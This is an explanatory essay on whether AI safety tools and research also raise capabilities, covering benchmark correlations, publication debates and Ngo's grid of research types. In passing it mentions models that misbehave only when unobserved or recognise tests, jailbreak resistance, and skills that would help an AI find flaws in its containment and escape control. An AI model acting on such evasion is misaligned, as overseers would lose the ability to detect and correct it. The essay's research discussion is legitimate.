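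Standard benchmarks are too small to measure the rarest failures. Five attempts at each of GAIA's 165 tasks make 825 runs. An agent that does serious damage in 0.1% of runs has a 44% chance of doing none in all 825. Safety engineers often require far lower failure rates. One industrial standard that Rabanser and colleagues cite requires the probability of a dangerous failure to be below 1 in 100,000. Demonstrating that by testing alone would take about 300,000 runs without a failure.

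Agents now do part of AI companies' research, so ordinary and severe failures also affect the pace of AI development differently. Newsroom America mentions a METR study suggesting that AI might have doubled the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. An interpretability tool that reduced ordinary mistakes in research agents would speed up AI development directly, even if no customer used it. A tool that only blocked rare destructive actions would have a much smaller effect, unless the risk of such actions was the reason the company didn't let its agents work unsupervised.

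## Proposed tests for telling safety research from capability research

A tool that catches an agent's mistakes could make the agent both safer and more capable. People deciding whether to fund, publish or restrict such a tool would want to know which effect is larger. Some researchers think experiments can settle this. Others would estimate the benefits on each side or judge the tool by the kind of work it involves. A few doubt that safety and capability research differ at all.

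### Measuring safety against general capability

A *capability externality* is a gain in AI capability that safety research produces as a side effect. Dan Hendrycks and his colleagues at the Center for AI Safety want people to measure these gains instead of arguing about them. They think safety research should improve a model's safety more than it improves everything else. They call it "safetywashing" to present a capability gain as a safety gain.

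If larger models automatically do better on a safety benchmark, a company can raise its score by training a larger model, without doing any safety research. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined how many popular safety benchmarks allow this.

The researchers first gave each of 26 chat models a single score for general capability. They collected results on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and rescaled each benchmark to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. They then found the weighted sum of these results that varies most between models, known as the first principal component. The capability score of model i is

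Σⱼ Bᵢⱼ · wⱼ,

where Bᵢⱼ is the model's rescaled result on benchmark j and wⱼ is the weight of that benchmark. This one number captured 71% of the variation in the models' results. Meta's Llama-3 70B scored 4.58, for example, and a small Qwen model with half a billion weights scored −7.56.

Next, they compared how the models ranked on capability and on each safety benchmark, using Spearman's correlation. If no models tie, this is

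ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on capability, and 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4 on safety. Then Σd² = 4 and ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 80%. The table gives some of the results. A higher safety score always means a safer model, so a negative correlation means that more capable models did worse.

| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
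|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, a skill used to test ways of supervising AI | 89% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers of the kind people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33% |
| GCG | Resisting automatically generated jailbreaks | −28% |
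| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer a user prefers | −67% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −88% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. TruthfulQA therefore tracks general capability at least as closely as a typical capability benchmark does. Ren and colleagues found this problem in about half of the safety benchmarks they studied.

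They also found that plausible arguments predicted the results poorly. For example, the jailbreak results fit the argument that resisting attacks is a separate skill from intelligence, just as a clever person can still be poisoned. But models' scores on ANLI, an older collection of questions chosen to fool language models, had a correlation of 81.5% with capability.

Even the formula for a score can matter. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy on MMLU, while another measure, root mean square calibration error, had a correlation of only 20%. To see why, let c be the confidence a model states and p the share of its answers that are right when it states that confidence. The Brier score is then essentially the average of

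(p − c)² + p(1 − p),

and lower is better. The first term measures calibration, and the second shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. A model that always states 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time has perfect calibration and a score of 0.24. A model that always states 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time is no better calibrated, but scores 0.09. A company could present this improvement as progress on calibration when only accuracy had changed.

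Ren and colleagues recommend that safety benchmark creators report these correlations and look for measures that don't rise with capability. They also advise safety researchers to concentrate on problems that making models larger won't solve. By this standard, sycophancy is a better target than common misconceptions.

But a correlation across models describes a benchmark, and people usually want to judge a piece of research. A probe might stop one chatbot from repeating misconceptions without changing its exam scores. The correlation between TruthfulQA and capability would still be about 81%, even though this improvement didn't come from greater capability. Researchers can avoid this problem by testing the same model with and without the new method. Ren and colleagues considered this but doubted that people would keep doing it. In earlier work on image recognition, researchers introduced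 measures that controlled for capability, but later studies gradually stopped using them.

Ren and colleagues did not cover interpretability, because it had no well-established benchmarks. Their figures can therefore show whether a benchmark that an interpretability team uses mostly measures capability, but not whether the team's tools increase capability.

### Testing one method on one model

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) made before-and-after comparisons on a large scale. Working in an Anthropic fellowship programme, they had AI agents search for training methods that fix alignment failures such as deception, sycophancy and hallucination. The agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, proposed 1,601 methods and tried them on open models with 2 to 7 billion weights.

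For each safety benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

(score after − score before) / (1 − score before).

Raising a score from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap to a perfect score. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of the fractions of the gap closed on each benchmark. Because the geometric mean multiplies these fractions, a method that closes half the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scores 0. This prevents an agent from doing well by fixing only the easiest benchmark.

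A method also had to pass a capability check on samples from MMLU, GSM8K and IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. The check rejected a method if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on any of the three lay entirely below the original model's. For all ten failures, the leading method improved safety on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

The capability check was much weaker than it sounds. It used 200 IFEval prompts, so a score of 75% has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, and the intervals around two such scores overlap unless the scores are about 12 points apart. IFEval scores fell for all ten selected methods, and five fell by between 9.5 and 12 points. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check can rule out a collapse but could miss a smaller loss.

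Any one of these drops could be chance, but if the training had no effect on IFEval and the ten tests were independent, the probability of all ten scores falling would be (1/2)¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000. The tests are not fully independent, because several failures share the same original model, but the methods probably did make the models somewhat worse at following instructions. Detecting a 3-point loss with the same rule would require a 1.5-point margin of error, and therefore 16 times as many prompts.

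The check can also detect only losses in capability, such as a large alignment tax. A method that made a model much better at mathematics would still pass. To measure a capability externality, researchers would also have to test for gains, eliciting both models' capabilities equally well.

### What benchmarks leave out

Even a perfect benchmark comparison would miss most of what people argue about RLHF. The forum post *Safety isn't safety without a social model* claims that advances in safety and alignment almost always bring AGI closer because they increase profits and improve developers' internal tools, neither of which changes a model's score.

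The models that Chen and colleagues' agents trained are safer and slightly less capable, so the work looks like safety research. But the agents are also a system for improving any score that a program can compute. Someone who replaced the deception benchmarks with programming benchmarks would have an automated capability researcher, and no test of the safer models would reveal this.

Defenders of measurement can reply that these wider effects are so hard to predict that anyone can claim whatever suits them. A benchmark comparison at least limits what people can claim about the model itself. This is a good reason to require such comparisons, but they address only the question about best performance and leave open the questions about users and the pace of AI development. The post also accepts that some ways of bringing AGI closer can make people safer, so a faster pace is not always bad.

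### Induction heads, H3 and Hyena

In late 2022, people who worried about such later uses found a real example in *mechanistic interpretability*, the branch of interpretability that tries to work out the steps of a network's computation.

Anthropic's researchers described a mechanism called an *induction head*, which helps a language model continue patterns it has seen earlier in a text. It relies on attention, the part of a transformer that lets each word draw on the words before it. Suppose a text mentions Priya Raman and later mentions Priya again. An attention head in an early layer adds a record to the activations at "Raman" that the previous word was "Priya". When "Priya" reappears, the induction head, in a later layer, uses that record to locate "Raman" and makes "Raman" more likely as the next word.

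Attention compares every word in a text with every earlier one, so its computation grows with n², where n is the number of words. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 words takes 10,000 times as much computation. A state space model instead updates a running summary as it reads. Its computation grows with n log n, so the same increase takes only about 170 times as much.

H3, short for Hungry Hungry Hippos, is a language model design that replaces most attention with state space models. The forum post *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* explains its connection to interpretability. The H3 researchers studied associative recall, a task in which a model reads a list of pairs, such as letters with numbers, and has to give the number paired with a certain letter. They drew on work on induction heads to sketch how a small attention model can solve this task. A later design, Hyena, built on H3, and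 its creators also credited research on how transformers work.

The post's author thought it unlikely that either design would become the best available or bring AGI much closer, but saw them as proof that understanding AI systems can also help improve them. Lawrence Chan, a safety researcher, replied in the comments that other designs had credited interpretability before. As far as he knew, none had contributed to a leading model, and none of the gains had lasted in larger models. That assessment may have come too early, because later state space models such as Mamba built on H3. The work on induction heads inspired H3, but H3 may not have depended on it, and nobody has shown how much longer H3 would have taken without it.

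### Weighing help to alignment against help to capabilities

Chan and Marius Hobbhahn wrote *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (Hobbhahn and Chan, 2023) partly out of concern about H3. They suggest judging each result by how easily it advances alignment compared with how easily it could advance capabilities.

Hobbhahn and Chan describe several ways in which interpretability could advance capabilities. A researcher trying to make a network easier to understand might accidentally find a better design, though the two knew of no case where this had happened. A finding can inspire someone else's design, as induction heads did. Interpretability tools can also speed up ordinary development by quickly showing whether a model has learned what its developers wanted.

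Hobbhahn and Chan accept that interpretability had done little for capabilities, but they fear that it was simply not good enough yet to help anyone. They expect the benefits for alignment and for capabilities to grow together. A simple formula shows why this would be a problem. Suppose a discovery of quality q brings a benefit of aq for alignment and cq for capabilities, and each unit of capability does x units of harm. The overall effect is

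aq − x · cq = (a − xc) · q.

Better research makes q larger, which increases the benefit if a is greater than xc and the harm if a is smaller. A harmless record while q was close to 0 is therefore weak evidence about whether a is greater than xc. The record is even less reassuring if most of the impact comes from a few major discoveries, as Hobbhahn and Chan expect, because publishing five minor results without causing harm reveals almost nothing about the risk of publishing a major one.

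The value of x is disputed too. Some researchers think part of alignment research has to happen in sequence, so adding people doesn't speed it up. Suppose one essential step takes ten years and AGI is eleven years away. A project that brings AGI forward by two years leaves too little time for that step, however much it helps with everything else. If most alignment work can wait until powerful systems exist to study, as Christiano expected, losing two years now matters much less.

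Hobbhahn and Chan propose that researchers first share risky work only with a few trusted people and organisations, and publish the rest widely. They do not recommend general secrecy, because publishing lets other researchers build on a result and correct it, and helps newcomers find jobs. Between private sharing and wide publication, a researcher could post on a forum where many readers care about alignment, or on a public preprint server. A conference paper is the most visible option and reaches many people who mainly want to improve AI. Hobbhahn and Chan advise caution in cases of doubt, since nobody can withdraw an idea once it has spread.

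They thought the most dangerous results were basic insights into how networks work, because these could lead to new designs. Probing seemed less risky to them, since detection methods usually have little effect on how developers build models. Three years later, Prasad and colleagues turned probes into a training reward. This shows how hard it is to guess a tool's later uses from its first one, though it doesn't show that publishing work on probes was a mistake.

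Considering different kinds of capability gain separately can make such guesses more precise. *Deconfusing "Capabilities vs. Alignment"* distinguished improving existing designs from discovering new ones. It argued that interpretability was unlikely to help much with improvements, because developers could already try out changes faster than the available tools could analyse them. Habryka countered that tools for visualising training often speed up this trial and error. The post was less certain about new designs, suggesting that developers might ignore interpretability for years and then rush into the field after one striking result.

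Under *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, one commenter argued that research that could help alignment and capabilities equally will mostly help capabilities, because capabilities work is easier and more people do it. The commenter therefore wanted interpretability researchers to focus on models' values, so that any use the work had would be for alignment. Another commenter replied that this does not follow, because one more way to improve capabilities may add little if many already exist, while a single workable approach to alignment could be enormously valuable. Narrowly focused research may also miss dangers nobody had thought to look for.

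### The case for and against keeping results private

Hobbhahn and Chan asked several researchers for their views. Ngo thought it was clearly good to publish almost all mechanistic interpretability research, and that there were far more important things to worry about. Stephen Casper, another safety researcher, pointed out that methods that make networks easier to understand often make them less capable. He also thought that if work is too risky to publish, it is often better not to do it.

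Another contributor considered interpretability harmless only because it was so primitive. In his view, detecting deception reliably may require understanding language models well enough to write one as good as GPT-2 by hand, without training. Researchers found current designs mostly by trial and error, so he expected this level of understanding to carry a high risk of huge gains in capability. He wanted researchers to set up confidentiality agreements before they needed them.

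Neel Nanda, who later helped announce Google DeepMind's change of direction, cared more about which research people choose to do than about whether they publish it. He hoped for a large field that valued scientific understanding, and said he would be sad if making models better became the way to gain status in it. Potts has since asked for nearly the opposite, that the field produce more improvements to models.

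Nanda made an exception for "interpretability-assisted RLHF", which he thought would easily improve both capabilities and alignment. He still considered it important to try, partly to find out whether training would break the interpretability tools and make failures harder to notice. Goodfire has since run an experiment of this kind, and the probes kept working in that case.

In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (Soares, 2023), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI, supported interpretability research but did not want all of it to stay public indefinitely. He thought the field was not yet close to insights that would greatly improve capabilities, and that secrecy would slow its growth. But he expected it to reach such insights before it became good enough to prevent a catastrophe,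 and thought it would need privacy by then. He preferred a network of researchers from different organisations who would share results freely with each other and promise not to use them to advance capabilities. He also thought it was much more urgent for people who openly work on capabilities to stop publishing.

One commenter on Soares's post argued that secrecy does more harm than he assumed, because software tools improve when thousands of people use them, complain and fix small faults. The commenter would accept capabilities arriving six months earlier if everyone could then look inside their models fairly easily. Another commenter suggested that interpretability could become more useful to capability researchers as training runs get more expensive, because trial and error would also get more expensive and it would be more valuable to understand a model before changing it.

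Researchers who wait until a discovery looks dangerous before withholding their work may already have published the steps leading up to it, and others could find the rest. The network Soares describes would therefore work best if researchers agreed on its rules before they had much to withhold.

### Ngo's grid

Estimates of future benefits depend on beliefs about AI on which researchers disagree, so Ngo looks at the character of the work instead. He argues in *Defining alignment research* that "alignment" and "capabilities" are primarily properties of AI systems, and that people run into trouble when they apply these words to research. A system can be good at many tasks, and it can have goals that match or conflict with what people want. People can use a discovery about neural networks to change either the system's abilities or its goals.

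Ngo gives several reasons why sorting research by its effects fails. Important discoveries often turn out to be useful far from where they began, as when physicists studying the motion of the stars found laws that also apply on Earth. Alignment researchers also disagree about which effects are good, because they disagree about how hard alignment is. And most machine learning research improves performance on a narrow task, which matters little for AGI. Ngo calls this applications research and counts it as neither alignment nor capabilities work.

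Ngo then proposes two features that make research more valuable for preventing misalignment. The first is attention to the worst case. Most developers want to improve average performance, but a dangerous system might misbehave only rarely, when it expects nobody to notice. He compares this to computer security, which in theory is part of good programming but in practice suffers unless a team prioritizes it.

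The second feature is an effort to understand a system's cognition. Ngo takes this from the history of psychology. In the middle of the twentieth century, behaviourists held that scientists could study only what people and animals do, not their mental states. Psychologists later found that they could not explain language or complex animal behaviour this way. Ngo thinks most AI researchers are still behaviourists, and that they won't be able to predict very capable systems from behaviour alone. He combines the two features in a grid, with an example of each kind of research:

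| | Average case | Pessimistic case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Engineering** | Scaling | RLHF | Adversarial robustness |
| **Science of behaviour** | Optimisation science | Scalable oversight | AI control |
| **Science of cognition** | Concept-based interpretability | Mechanistic interpretability | Agent foundations |

Scaling means training larger models with more data and computing power, and optimisation science is the study of training algorithms. Adversarial robustness is resistance to deliberate attacks. Scalable oversight helps people supervise systems whose work they can't easily judge. AI control covers measures to prevent harm even from a model whose goal is to cause it, and agent foundations is a mathematical theory of systems that pursue goals.

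Ngo defines capabilities research as work near the top left corner of the grid and alignment research as work near the bottom right, with everything else on a spectrum between them. Mechanistic interpretability is close to the alignment end, but Ngo lists interpretability among the kinds of alignment research that may advance capabilities.

A commenter on the post suggested four changes. The first was to ask whether the work explains the underlying mechanism, because research that takes a network's internals into account can still be shallow, for instance if it finds only that changing some setting improves performance. The second was to replace the question about the worst case with whether a method can work when a single failure would be catastrophic, since a method that needs repeated repairs is no use then. The third was to have research cover the human side, because people are often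 confused about what they want from an AI. The fourth was to prefer precise mathematical claims to vague ones.

These changes make the grid a better guide to what is worth working on, but not a better test for capability externalities. A precise explanation of how a network learns could be what someone needs to build a better one. The commenter accepts that the preferred kinds of research can also help capabilities, but favors them because the other kinds are often enough to advance capabilities and unlikely to be enough to solve alignment.

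Ngo puts agent foundations in the bottom right corner of his grid, as the best example of alignment research, but he notes that MIRI kept its work on agent foundations secret because it might advance capabilities. Researchers may therefore consider their work too risky to publish even when it has both of the features Ngo recommends.

Another commenter under *Defining alignment research* proposed a simpler definition, based on whether a researcher's main goal is to make AI aligned or to make it more capable. People usually state their goals openly, and a researcher can judge their own goals more easily than the distant effects of their work. Ngo objected that readers would have to investigate a researcher's private life to classify a paper. His example was Chris Olah, a founder of modern interpretability research who cares about alignment but is also fascinated by neural networks for their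 own sake. Ngo also feared that grants would go to people who had learned to say the right things. The commenter replied that grantmakers should judge a proposal by how useful it is for alignment, which is sensible but again requires them to predict the effects of the research.

### Where steering falls

Ngo does not place activation steering in his grid, and its position depends on how someone uses it. Sinii and colleagues trained steering vectors to raise scores on maths problems. That is engineering to improve average performance, so it belongs near the top left. Wurgaft and colleagues used steering to study how a model represents the days of the week. That is research on cognition, but it has no particular connection to rare failures, so it fits best at the bottom left.

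Anthropic's researchers steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 to make it less likely to recognise tests. This was closer to alignment research because they were looking for hidden misbehaviour. But they could do it without understanding most of the mechanism, so the work was closer to engineering than to a science of cognition.

A funder could use the grid to choose between these projects, because their aims and designs differ, but a regulator could not use it to decide whether to permit steering as a technique. Once a team publishes a better way to find steering vectors, the method's place in the grid does not limit what others use it for.

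### Is control itself a capability?

A commenter under Soares's post took a more radical view, arguing that effective alignment research is "very powerful capability research, almost by definition", because being able to steer or constrain a powerful AI system is itself a very powerful ability.

A developer who gains control of an AI system may get far more out of it, but it does not follow that the system's best obtainable performance has risen. Similarly, someone who learns to ride a strong horse can travel much further, though the horse is no faster than before.

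Some forms of control, however, make a model less useful to its users. Reliably stopping a model from explaining how to make a biological weapon gives the developer more control but removes something users could previously get from the model. Ren and colleagues found that more capable models had more of the knowledge that could help with such weapons, so safety work in this area has to counteract that trend.

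AI can also become more capable without any progress on safety. *Alignment and capabilities*, another forum post, considers a future in which developers can choose an AI's innate drives, much as evolution shaped people's. Nobody yet knows which drives would make the AI honest and kind, but developers could build a useful AI without knowing. Some sociopaths are highly competent, and an AI like them could make plans, do science and earn a lot of money for as long as its owners could control it.

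Safety research and capability research partly overlap. The overlap is large when a model fails because it misinterprets what people want, since fixing this makes the model both better behaved and more useful. The overlap is smaller when a model correctly interprets what people want but pursues a different goal, or when the research aims to prevent uses that customers would pay for.

Another commenter thought the overlap could be an advantage. If alignment work makes AI more capable, the alignment tax is negative and companies have a commercial reason to adopt the work. But organisations that set out to do alignment research might then end up building the most powerful systems, and would have to decide what to do with them.

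Some safety researchers want to improve AI at skills that alignment research needs, such as philosophical reasoning, so that AI can do more of that research. *Differential acceleration of alignment-relevant capabilities* (2026) argues against this, because the same weaknesses hold back AI in both alignment and capability research. For example, current models reason poorly about messy conceptual questions and are unreliable when nobody can check the answer. It also warns that narrow techniques can have broader effects. Asking a model to think step by step, which looked like a simple way to elicit better answers, helped lead to reasoning models.

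A commenter who works on making AI better at philosophy replied that training on philosophy might teach a model to apply reasoning skills it already has to a new subject. The commenter compared this to one of the last speakers of Ainu, a language of northern Japan, teaching it to language models, which could make them much better at debating ethics in Ainu without improving how they debate it in English. The commenter also argued that AI companies already work so hard on research skills that outsiders can add little, and worried more about skills that companies aren't trying to develop but that would help an AI escape human control, such as finding flaws in the methods meant to contain it.

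*Differential acceleration of alignment-relevant capabilities* accepts that philosophy is probably less useful for capability research than for alignment, and says its position should be reconsidered if someone improved a narrow skill by a method that did not also work elsewhere. Researchers could test part of this by training one copy of a model on philosophical arguments and another on an equal amount of unrelated text, then having experts grade both copies on new alignment problems and on tasks from AI development. If the philosophy training helped only with the alignment problems, that would be good evidence that the skills are separable. The test would not show whether other developers could use the same training method to teach different skills.
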